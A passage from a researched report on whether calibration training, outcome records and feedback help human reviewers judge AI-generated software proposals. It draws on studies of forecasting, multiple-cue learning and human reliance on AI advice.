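After the course, the reviewer rates the 800 proposals at 4% instead of 2%, and the 130 at 15% instead of 10%. The rating for the 130 is now about right, but the rating for the 800 was already too pessimistic and is now more so. The reliability term gets slightly worse, from 0.0005 to 0.0006 or 0.0007. At the 2.4% threshold, the reviewer now rejects all 930 proposals, and the organisation loses the net gain of 390B from the 800. At the 20% threshold, the decisions stay the same.

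The course would help a reviewer who had given every approval a risk of 1%, because 3% is closer to the truth. So an organisation should find out whether its reviewers are overconfident or underconfident before it trains them. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis that found underconfidence across more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts. They also cite related work that found underconfidence was greatest where analysts were under the most pressure to account for their judgements. Reviewers who expect blame for a bad approval might also start out underconfident.

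Lower confidence will also turn some of a reviewer's approvals into rejections, but never the reverse. It moves the stated risk of failure towards 50%, which is well above any sensible threshold for rejecting proposals when failures are serious. Rejected proposals produce no outcomes, so the records can't show that the reviewer has become too cautious.

### Does the training transfer, and does it always work?

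There is only weak evidence that reviewers who train on quiz questions, where the answers are available at once, can apply the skill to AI proposals. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvements on several related tasks and none on two others. Kelly and Mandel's analysts did not improve consistently on two tasks, even though both were about city populations and the course had included both types of question.

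*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) reports a more hopeful result. In a forecasting tournament, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of the app's training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so the result suggests that people can apply what they learn to another subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it only a proof of concept, because the effect was modest and no earlier study had reported anything similar.

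Other researchers have tried to make feedback easier to learn from. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, relied on user testing to decide what properties a score for trainees should have. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, then tested a version of the logarithmic score designed to be more intuitive. In two experiments, 610 and 871 participants chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another also saw their score each time and learned at the end of each block of questions whether they had been over- or underconfident. Calibration did not improve in either group.

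This result fits poorly with a pattern that Niu and Harvey had found in earlier research. Outcome feedback had generally reduced biased confidence when the questions were similar, but not when they were unrelated. Martin and Mandel's questions were all of the same kind, yet feedback had no effect. One possible reason is that, as Martin and Mandel note, the successful methods usually involve intensive sessions with experienced trainers. But the football students improved without a trainer, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation.

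The rest of the literature is also mixed. Stone and Opel reduced overconfidence with performance feedback, as did trainers in the Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) reports an experiment in which forecasters became less overconfident but worse calibrated after outcome feedback.

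Small samples may explain some of the disappointing results. Perceptronics warns that feedback based on few cases can mislead people. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reviewer gives 20 proposals a 10% risk of failure each. There is a 12% chance that none of them fails and a 13% chance that four or more do. So in about a quarter of such batches, the reviewer would seem to have either greatly overestimated the risk or underestimated it by at least half. Adjusting to each batch would make the reviewer less calibrated.

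### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters and experienced bridge players are the standard examples of good calibration. Kelly and Mandel list them together with racetrack bettors and note that all of them get timely feedback on their judgements. A forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player knows within minutes whether a contract succeeded.

Feedback probably helps weather forecasters and bettors, but their good calibration may have other explanations too. They make the same kind of judgement over and over, so what they learn about one case applies to the next. Forecasters can also consult computer forecasts and records of how often it rains at that time of year. Bettors who judge the odds badly may run out of money and stop, which would leave the better ones for researchers to study. These explanations are hard to separate because nobody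 has randomly assigned people to spend years forecasting the weather with or without feedback.

Prompt and repeated feedback doesn't always make people well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel cite a study by Foster and colleagues (2017) in which students were still overconfident after thirteen exams in one class. Some people are also well calibrated without training, as a third of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants were on some tasks.

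A reviewer of software changes has some of a weather forecaster's advantages. The decisions are similar to one another, and about half of the known fixes come within a week. But the reviewer sees a proposal's outcome only if they approve it, whereas a forecaster learns whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

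## Does feedback make people better at telling good cases from bad?

The feedback that made forecasters and analysts less confident included little information about how the cases differed. Stone and Opel tested whether people get better at telling cases apart when they receive feedback about the cases instead of about their own performance.

### Dating works of art

Eighty-four students who knew little about art history looked at 100 slides, mostly of paintings and sculptures, for 12 seconds each. For every slide, the experimenters named two periods, such as medieval and Renaissance, and the students gave the probability that the work came from the later one. Half the slides were hard (students in an earlier test had got about 60% of them right) and half were easy (about 80%).

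The experimenters then divided the students at random into three groups. In the performance feedback group, each student spent a few minutes with an experimenter, looking at a graph that compared their stated probabilities with the results, and heard advice about avoiding extreme answers. The environmental feedback group heard a 30-minute lecture on the features of each period. The third group did an unrelated task. Everyone then dated another 100 slides. The table gives each group's results before and after training. Discrimination is the resolution term of the Brier score, so higher is better.

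| | Overconfidence | Discrimination | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: performance feedback | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 56% → 58% |
| Hard slides: lecture | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 57% → 71% |
| Hard slides: neither | 0.19 → 0.17 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 58% → 60% |
| Easy slides: performance feedback | 0.04 → −0.02 | 0.106 → 0.116 | 73% → 75% |
| Easy slides: lecture | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 74% → 81% |
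| Easy slides: neither | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.112 → 0.135 | 75% → 79% |

On the hard slides, performance feedback cut overconfidence by nearly half but did not improve discrimination. The lecture raised discrimination by about 70% and did not change overconfidence. On the easy slides, the lecture nearly tripled overconfidence.

The students who had seen their graphs mostly stopped answering 0% or 100% and stayed between 30% and 70%. Their Brier scores on the hard slides improved only from 0.293 to 0.259, which was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The lecture group scored 0.233. Feedback about confidence had reduced the penalty for overconfidence, while the lecture had given people information they could use to judge the slides.

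The easy slides are weaker evidence for the lecture, because students who received no training also became better at discriminating between them, which Stone and Opel had not expected, and the lecture group's advantage over the untrained students was not significant. The lecture group could also consult their notes during the second test, which came straight after the training, so the experiment can't show how much they would have remembered a month later. That may matter less at work, where an organisation can keep a list of warning signs on the reviewer's screen.

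Stone and Opel suspect that the lecture made students overconfident because it presented the features of each period as firm rules. In an earlier experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people studied samples of European and American handwriting and had to work out the differences themselves. They identified 71% of samples correctly, compared with 51% for untrained people, and their overconfidence fell.

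Telling people how well they discriminate doesn't seem to make them better at it. Benson and Önkal had people forecast football results in four sessions of 55 forecasts each. Feedback about calibration improved calibration, in a single step between the second and third sessions. Feedback about resolution, or how well they discriminated, had very little effect, much like simply showing them the outcomes. People who learn that their resolution is poor still don't know what to look at in the next game.

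Stone and Opel discuss one exception, a 1988 study by Sharp and colleagues in which performance feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. They think the feedback may have led people to use a wider variety of probabilities, which can raise the discrimination score even when people know no more than before. An organisation that tracks its reviewers' discrimination scores should therefore keep the number of possible ratings fixed.

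### What an outcome leaves open

An outcome record contains more than the graphs did, because it has the result of every approved case. In principle, a reviewer could learn from those results which features go with failure. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1950s. In a typical experiment, as the Brunswik Society (2022) describes it, a person makes a series of predictions from several imperfect cues, some more reliable than others, and may see the right answer after each prediction.

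It is hard to learn from outcomes which cases are likely to fail. Suppose a reviewer approves a software change that is large, edits the payment system, has few tests and comes from a new AI model, and the change fails. The reviewer can't tell which of the four features to take more seriously next time, or whether the failure was just bad luck. To find out, the reviewer would need to see the features in many combinations and remember the results. Successes can mislead too. If 15% of changes to the payment system fail, there is a 44% chance that the first five all succeed, and the reviewer may decide that such changes are safe.

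Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers from five decades of this research, with almost 320,000 judgements. They used a formula that, in its simplest form, splits accuracy into three parts:

accuracy = matching × consistency × predictability

Accuracy is the correlation between people's judgements and what happened. Matching measures how closely the weights people give to the cues agree with the correct weights. Consistency measures how steadily people apply their own weights, and predictability measures how well the outcome can be predicted from the cues. On average, matching, consistency and predictability were each about 0.8, and accuracy was 0.55. Training a reviewer can improve only matching and consistency.

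With practice, people's accuracy rose by 0.18, or 44%, over an average of 103 trials. But the only feedback that reliably added to the improvement in matching and consistency was information about the task, such as the correct weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that it helped to show people the outcomes or to tell them which weights they had been using. They also cite Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) for the finding that seeing outcomes may hinder learning when the task is uncertain.

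The case for task information is less solid than this makes it sound. The comparison is between studies that differed in many other ways, and Karelaia and Hogarth report no similar effect of task information on overall accuracy. The combined score for matching and consistency rose by 0.35 in studies that gave task information, but it also rose by 0.28 in studies that gave no feedback at all. (These figures come from the working paper, which covers 259 task settings. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249.)

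*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* reports another experiment, in which 972 people made 300 predictions each and most groups also received summaries of earlier trials. None of the summaries helped, and every kind except the percentage of correct answers made performance worse. The cues and outcomes had only two values each, which makes the experiment closer to a reviewer's situation than most of this research, since a proposal either fails or doesn't. In later experiments of the same kind, extra feedback helped when it let people work out whether each cue made an outcome more or less likely. A plain statement that changes to the payment system fail more often may therefore help a reviewer more than a table of weights.

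### Learning which adviser to trust

People seem to learn more from outcomes when they are judging advisers. In *Combining forecasts*, Fischer and Harvey (1999) asked people to combine several forecasts into one. In earlier studies, which did not show people the outcomes, the combined forecasts were worse than a simple average. When Fischer and Harvey showed the outcome after each combined forecast, people learned to weight the separate forecasts appropriately.

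Even then, they were not significantly better than the simple average, because their judgements still varied at random. A formula that applied each person's own weights consistently beat the average. People beat the simple average themselves once they could see each forecaster's average error, updated every period.

Advisers are probably easier to learn about than cues because each adviser makes a prediction that people can check. If one forecaster predicts 95, another predicts 140 and the true figure is 100, that single outcome is evidence about both forecasters. A cue, such as the size of a software change, makes no prediction. So a reviewer who gets proposals from several AI systems could probably learn from the record which system to trust most. Showing the reviewer a running failure rate for each system, as Fischer and Harvey did with average errors, would be better than relying on the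 reviewer's memory. In *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, Harvey (2005) similarly advises people who adjust a statistical model's output to keep records that let them check their past adjustments.

Reviewers who also work out their own answers may weigh the AI's recommendations less well. Harvey and Harries (2004) found that people became worse at combining forecasts from better-informed advisers after making their own forecasts of the same outcomes, and that they gave extra weight to forecasts they believed were theirs. An outcome record doesn't require reviewers to solve the problem first, because they can state a probability of failure after seeing the proposal.

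Learning which system to trust also helps reviewers tell good cases from bad, but only coarsely. A reviewer who learns that one system's proposals fail 6% of the time and another's 2% knows where failures are more common, but still can't identify which of the first system's proposals will fail.

### The Good Judgment Project

The results so far suggest that calibration and discrimination need separate training. The best evidence against this comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for hundreds of world events, such as whether Italy's prime minister would leave office by a certain date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when the researchers randomly assigned volunteers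 to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for biases such as overconfidence. For the second year, the researchers also grouped the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, a practice they called tracking.

All three measures improved both calibration and resolution. These were the average Brier scores in the second year, on Brier's original doubled scale, for forecasts in the middle two weeks of each question:

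| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in a team | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The elite teams scored 0.19.

Feedback can't explain why the other groups of forecasters did better than the untrained people working alone, because those people could see their own Brier scores too. If people had been learning from their scores, those who had taken part for longer should have done better. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found no difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years of experience. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found no significant improvement in Brier scores from having taken part before. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both averaged 0.39.

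Chang and colleagues do think that practice helped in another way, because people who revised their forecasts more often were more accurate. But later revisions can draw on later news, which could also explain the accuracy. Every group received feedback, so it may still have mattered. The effects of training lasted the whole year, and Moore and colleagues suggest that feedback may have helped sustain them.

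Teams got something closer to environmental feedback, because members shared news articles and explained their reasoning to each other. Members who commented more were more accurate. The elite teams' results are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose people who were already good forecasters. Those teams also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. An organisation could copy the selection without teaching anyone, by using its outcome record to find its best reviewers and giving them the most difficult proposals.

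The project's papers give different impressions of what the training did. Moore and colleagues conclude that it mainly reduced overconfidence. Among people working alone, average confidence fell from 64.9% to 63.5%, while the share of correct forecasts rose only from 60.7% to 61.5%. Mellers and colleagues found that training also improved resolution, with stronger statistical evidence for this than for an improvement in calibration.

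*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers an explanation that fits both results. It splits forecasting error into bias (a general tendency to go too high or too low), missing information, and noise, which is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. In one example, people estimate the probability that two coin tosses will both be heads. A person who sees only the first toss should say 50% if it is heads and 0% if it is tails. Another person sees the first toss and an unrelated one, mistakes the unrelated toss for the second, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

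Both people have the same useful information, but the second person's resolution is only a third of the first person's (0.021 compared with 0.0625). The second person is also badly overconfident, because two heads come up only half the times they say 100%. If the second person learned to ignore the irrelevant toss, their calibration and resolution would both improve without their learning anything new about the coins.

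According to Satopää and colleagues, training, teams and tracking all worked mainly by reducing noise. Training was meant to correct biases, but it hardly changed bias (from 0.46 to 0.45 on their model's scale). A blog summary of the paper, Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, adds that training reduced noise only a little, while teams reduced it a lot and also brought in more information in the short term. The split between bias, noise and information depends on the model's assumptions, including that forecasters are unaware of their own noise.

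The tournament shows that people can get better at telling good cases from bad without environmental feedback, if their judgements are noisy to begin with. Reviewers' judgements may well be noisy, in that a reviewer who rates a proposal at 2% in the morning might have rated it at 10% in the afternoon. Slides from the business school INSEAD (2023) recommend combining several people's judgements and running noise audits, in which an organisation checks how much people's judgements of the same cases differ. An organisation can do both without knowing any outcomes.

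The tournament also suggests which lessons to teach. In the fourth year, trained forecasters explaining a forecast could tick which of ten principles they had used. Chang and colleagues report that only the use of comparison classes, which means asking how often something happened in similar cases, was associated with significantly better scores. Forecasters chose when to use the principle, so it may not have caused the better scores. Post-mortem analysis was associated with worse scores, probably because people do post-mortems after bad forecasts. An organisation with an outcome record already has a comparison class, whereas for most world events somebody has to look for one.

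### Turning a log into environmental feedback

Suppose the organisation from the earlier example looks through its 930 approvals and finds that 100 of them were for edits to the payment system. Of these, 15 failed (15%), compared with 15 of the other 830 (1.8%). The reviewer now knows that half of the failures came from about a ninth of the approvals, and can spend more time on future edits to the payment system or ask for extra tests.

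Whether this improves the reviewer's discrimination depends on what the reviewer had noticed already. If all 100 were among the 130 proposals that the reviewer had rated at 10%, the finding would be no news. The organisation can check, because the record includes the reviewer's ratings:

| | Edited the payment system | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2% | 6 of 40 failed | 4 of 760 failed | 10 of 800 failed |
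| Rated 10% | 9 of 60 failed | 11 of 70 failed | 20 of 130 failed |
| Total | 15 of 100 failed | 15 of 830 failed | 30 of 930 failed |

In this example, proposals that already worried the reviewer fail about 15% of the time, whether or not they change the payment system. But six of the 40 payment system changes that had seemed safe failed. Those 40 are the cases the reviewer needs to hear about.

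If the reviewer moved these 40 cases into the riskier group, resolution would rise from 0.0024 to 0.0033. If each success gains B and each failure loses 40B, approving all 800 cases would bring a net gain of 390B, while approving only the remaining 760 would bring 596B. Recalibrating the reviewer's ratings could not have produced this improvement.

The wording of the finding also matters. A rule such as "changes to the payment system are dangerous" resembles the firm rules in the art history lecture and might make reviewers just as overconfident. It would be more accurate to say that 15 out of 100 such changes failed, so that reviewers also know 85 succeeded. The lecture group had no performance feedback to correct their overconfidence, and Stone and Opel recommend giving people both kinds of feedback. An organisation with a record can do this by continuing to show reviewers how their ratings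 compare with the results.

### Patterns that arise by chance

If the payment system had nothing to do with failure, we would expect about three of the 30 failures to fall among those 100 approvals. There were 15, and the chance of getting at least that many by accident is less than one in a million.

Real patterns will often be weaker and harder to tell from chance. Suppose that seven of 100 approvals with some feature failed (7%), compared with 23 of the other 830 (2.8%). If the feature had nothing to do with failure, the chance of seeing seven or more failures among those 100 would be 3.4%. But an analyst looking for patterns will test many features, which might include the programming language, the time of day and the length of the description. With 20 unrelated features of this size, there is about a 50% chance that at least one looks this bad.

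When reviewers learn a false pattern, their ratings will vary with something unrelated to the outcome, which adds noise and makes them worse at telling good cases from bad. Satopää and colleagues, drawing on work by Kahneman and others, note that people tend to see patterns and find noise hard to accept, so reviewers may not be sceptical enough of a finding that comes with a plausible story.

To guard against chance patterns, the organisation can list the features it will test before looking at the failures, then check any pattern it finds against later approvals. An unrelated feature that reached seven failures by luck would have a 3.4% chance of doing so again in another 930 approvals like these. Even a real pattern will probably look weaker the second time, because the analyst chose it for being striking. The check has to come before reviewers act on the pattern, since a reviewer who rejects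 every proposal with the feature prevents the outcomes that could show it was harmless.

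## What have experiments found when people see how AI advice turned out?

Most experiments on AI advice never tell people whether the advice was right. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 74 studies that compared people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. On average, people with the AI's help did worse than the better of the other two. They did better than both when people alone outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when it outperformed people.

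In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that the participants had never had a chance to learn. They reexamined the 74 studies and found that only ten gave outcome feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback.

### Ten studies with feedback

Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference in performance, in standard deviations, between people using AI and the better of people alone or AI alone. A value above zero means the combination beat both. The last column gives 95% intervals in brackets.

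| | Without feedback | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Where people also saw explanations | −0.31 | 0.30 | 0.60 (0 to 0.94) |

The differences are medians from a statistical model, so they don't exactly equal one column minus the other. Feedback made no clear difference when people saw no explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that an AI's explanations help mainly when people can check them against results.

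None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The table therefore compares different experiments, with different tasks, people and AI systems. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks where people were better able to correct the AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time adjusting for one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effect never changed. This makes it less likely that any one of those characteristics explains the result, but unrecorded differences could still explain it. The figure for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 results in four studies.

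The comparison may understate the benefit of feedback, because most of the studies reported average performance over the whole session, including the early cases, when people had not yet learned anything.

### Trusting the AI more, or trusting it in the right cases

Better performance with feedback could mean two different things. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. On each question, a person either follows the AI or gives the opposite answer. At first the person follows it on 60 questions, unable to tell which answers are right, and so accepts 60% of both the right and the wrong answers. The table shows some ways feedback could change this.

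| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 48 | 12 | 56 |
| Follows the AI more often | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Chooses better when to follow it | 56 | 4 | 72 |
| Does both | 78 | 10 | 88 |

The person who follows the AI more often has learned only that it is usually right, and now accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The person who chooses better still follows the AI on 60 questions, but has learned to spot most of its mistakes. Their scores are almost the same, so we can't tell which kind of learning took place if an experiment reports only accuracy.

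General trust also can't make a reviewer more accurate than the AI. Someone who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time can do no better than follow it every time and score 80%, which an organisation could achieve without a reviewer. To score higher, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, which is the skill we want from reviewers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice and to act upon that discrimination". People who follow an accurate AI on everything may perform well, but under this definition they are only complying. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes the same distinction by splitting the loss from imperfect decisions into a part due to following the AI too often or too rarely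 and a part due to not telling apart the cases where it should and shouldn't be followed.

In the results from Berger and colleagues, if the AI is the better of the two, people can bring g up to zero just by following it every time. On yes-or-no tasks, only values above zero require them to recognise some of its mistakes. The estimate with feedback was 0.12, but its interval ran from −0.28 to 0.34, so it is quite possible that people mostly learned whether to trust the AI or themselves. Berger and colleagues also found, in three studies with data on every trial, that participants learned to side with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals, which is again mainly evidence about general reliance.

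### Predicting second dates

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) assigned feedback at random in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. Their 2021 preprint, *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, describes two online experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the probability that each couple would want a second date. They then saw an AI's predictions for the same couples and could revise their estimates. Some participants learned the real outcome after each revision. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions.

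The experiments measured general reliance directly. They took the gap between a person's first answer and the AI's, and calculated the share of it that the person moved towards the AI's answer. Feedback raised reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Accuracy improved less, by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.05 in the other, where the gain was not statistically significant.

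Ahn and colleagues did not measure whether people could tell the AI's good predictions from its bad ones, but their breakdown of the errors gives a strong hint. These are the results for people who saw no charts:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that improved after advice | 57% | 57% |
| Average fall in error when they improved | 31% | 43% |
| Predictions that got worse after advice | 21% | 23% |
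| Average rise in error when they got worse | 62% | 72% |
| Overall change in error | −14.6% | −18.5% |

Feedback led people to move their answers further towards the AI's, both when this helped and when it hurt. If they had learned to recognise bad predictions, the harm should have shrunk. The groups that saw charts showed much the same pattern. Errors fell overall because the AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so moving towards its answers usually helped.

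Ten couples, plus two for practice, may be too few for people to learn anything subtler. But an exploratory analysis found that people did react to single outcomes. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their next prediction tended to be less accurate. This looks like an overreaction to bad luck, because one couple's decision is a poor guide to how good the AI's prediction for another couple will be.

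The experiments also cast doubt on the larger estimate from Berger and colleagues. If feedback works mainly by letting people check an AI's explanations, it should have had a larger effect when people also saw the charts. Ahn and colleagues tested this with a randomised comparison, which the 74 studies lacked, and found no such interaction for either reliance or accuracy. However, the charts only listed how much each factor mattered, and another kind of explanation might have been easier to check.

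### Feedback about the person instead of the aid

People may ignore good advice because they think too highly of their own judgement. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) tested this with a statistical equation in place of an AI. Participants played lawyers predicting whether prospective jurors would support allowing terminally ill patients to end their lives. They were given five facts about each juror, such as age and church attendance. On new cases the equation was right 74% of the time, and participants could see its answer by clicking a button.

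In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. Half of the students learned the right answer after each of the first 120. This feedback made no detectable difference to their test results. With access to the equation, both groups were right 65% of the time and overconfident by 11 or 12 percentage points. Students who had received feedback looked at the equation on 30% of the test cases, compared with 43% for the others, although this difference could be due to chance.

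The students were especially bad at judging when to overrule the equation. When they disagreed with it, those with and without feedback were both right only about 25% of the time. The equation was wrong on 26% of new cases, so overruling it at random would have worked about as well. Afterwards, students without feedback estimated that they had been right in 61% of their disagreements, while those with feedback estimated 49%. Seeing 120 outcomes had made students somewhat more modest in hindsight, but they still did no better than chance at identifying where the equation failed.

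A second experiment, with 148 paid participants, gave everyone outcome feedback and added two treatments. Some people had to stop every 40 cases and say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Some saw bar charts comparing their average confidence with their accuracy, including a separate chart for disagreements. Neither treatment reduced overconfidence, but the pauses led people to look at the equation more often and made their confidence a slightly better guide to which answers were right. Sieck and Arkes suspect that the pauses worked by getting people used to the equation.

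The third experiment was the first to succeed. After 60 cases, 38 of the 75 students saw a chart of their confidence and accuracy, then had to answer questions about it from memory. They entered both figures, said whether they were over- or underconfident, and worked out how far they should adjust. The equation became available only after they had done this.

| | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
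|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct answers | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 10 | 6 |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers (percentage points) | 5 | 5 |

This experiment measured both general reliance and discrimination, and only general reliance changed. The last row measures discrimination, since people who can tell when they are right should be more confident on those occasions. A person who agreed with the equation on a random 78% of cases would be right about 63% of the time, and one who agreed on a random 87% would be right about 68% of the time. The students' gain in accuracy is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if they had followed the equation more often but got no better at choosing when to follow it.

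For an organisation, it is encouraging that the students had to do something with the feedback. The charts in the second experiment had no detectable effect, although they contained more information. They came with only one question, which people answered with the chart still in view. A monthly report that reviewers can glance at and close may be no more effective.

### When a good record makes bad advice more convincing

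The advice in these experiments was a number or a yes or no. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot that could argue its case. In their third experiment, which had 420 participants, one assistant gave the right answer to each of four questions and another gave the wrong answer to all four. Half the participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, where the participant had already given the right answer with great confidence, the assistant always argued for the wrong one. These are the shares of people who ended up agreeing with it:

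| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference. People who had heard four false answers in a row were still willing to accept a fifth. With feedback, they quickly learned which kind of assistant they had, and the same was true when the assistant stated an answer without discussion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, gave no explicit feedback and found no learning among its participants as a whole.

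The 67% is the more worrying figure for human review. These people had correctly learned that the assistant was reliable, so they gave up an answer they had got right on their own. Their trust was reasonable, because four right answers out of four are good evidence that the next will be right too. But a long run of successful proposals could likewise lead a reviewer to drop a correct objection to a bad one.

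The third experiment measured only general reliance, because the final advice was always wrong. The first experiment comes closer to measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad. All 123 participants received four rounds of feedback, then advice on a final question they were unsure about. The advice was true for about half of them. They could not tell whether it was good, accepting it 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false, a difference that could easily be chance.

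People sometimes resisted false advice when they knew more about the question. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, before anyone had seen an outcome, participants who disagreed with the assistant and started out very confident came round to its view 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, people who received no feedback didn't show this difference in their first conversations, but it emerged over later ones. In the fourth experiment, where everyone received feedback and the assistant was a newer model, people accepted 78% of its true final answers and 63% of its false ones, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Since everyone in that experiment received feedback, it can't show whether feedback helped.

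Asking people four questions with an assistant that is always right or always wrong is a good way to test whether they notice a track record. But such a record has no pattern that could help people learn in which cases a generally good assistant makes mistakes, so the test can't show what they would learn from a year of mixed results.

### How fast beliefs about accuracy change

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tracked how people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy changed from one case to the next. They had 240 people work with a simulated AI on ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on pictures. Before each case, people chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI. Afterwards they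 saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the rule for how much a given piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone starts out thinking that the AI is right 50% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen ten cases. After one right answer, their estimate should rise to 54.5%, but a typical participant's would have risen only to about 52.4%. Biswas and colleagues worked out how firmly each person held their first belief by asking what they would think after one right or one wrong answer, so the "half" depends on people having answered those hypothetical questions well.

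Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Someone who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, since a person who knows that the same system is handling both tasks has some reason to use its performance on one to estimate its performance on the other. Doing so could still mislead them badly in this experiment, because the AI that was right on 90% of the picture questions was right on only 30% of the grammar questions.

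All of this learning was about the AI's overall accuracy. Its errors came at random points within each task, so people could not learn which answers were wrong. They were much more likely to hand a case to the AI when they thought it was accurate. An organisation that shows its reviewers a running failure rate for each AI system should also split that rate by kind of work and give the number of cases it is based on.

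Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish learning about an AI, which helps people give its advice a more suitable weight, from learning from it, which makes them better at the task on their own. In their experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with help from models that varied in complexity and transparency. Transparent models, particularly simple ones, helped people make better predictions on their own later. Opaque models and more complex transparent ones did more to reduce people's discounting of good advice. That reduction improved how people weighted the advice, but it is again a change in general reliance. The experiment compared types of AI, so it did not test whether outcome feedback works.

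People can also learn caution from an AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then saw an AI's prediction after each of their own, and finally worked with neither. The AI was right 94% of the time, but its original probabilities were much more cautious than they needed to be. In the group that saw these probabilities, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration did not improve for people who saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, or for those who saw only the predicted category. The group that saw the cautious probabilities did not become clearly better than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. The experiment measured how people judged the cells after the AI was removed,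 so it did not test either kind of reliance on the AI's advice.

### Which clues to look at

To learn which of an AI's answers are wrong, people need a clue that varies between answers, such as the AI's confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles along with an AI's recommendation and confidence score. Well-calibrated scores raised accuracy by 20%, and badly calibrated ones by only 2%. People tended to accept wrong recommendations when the AI's confidence was high and reject correct ones when it was low.

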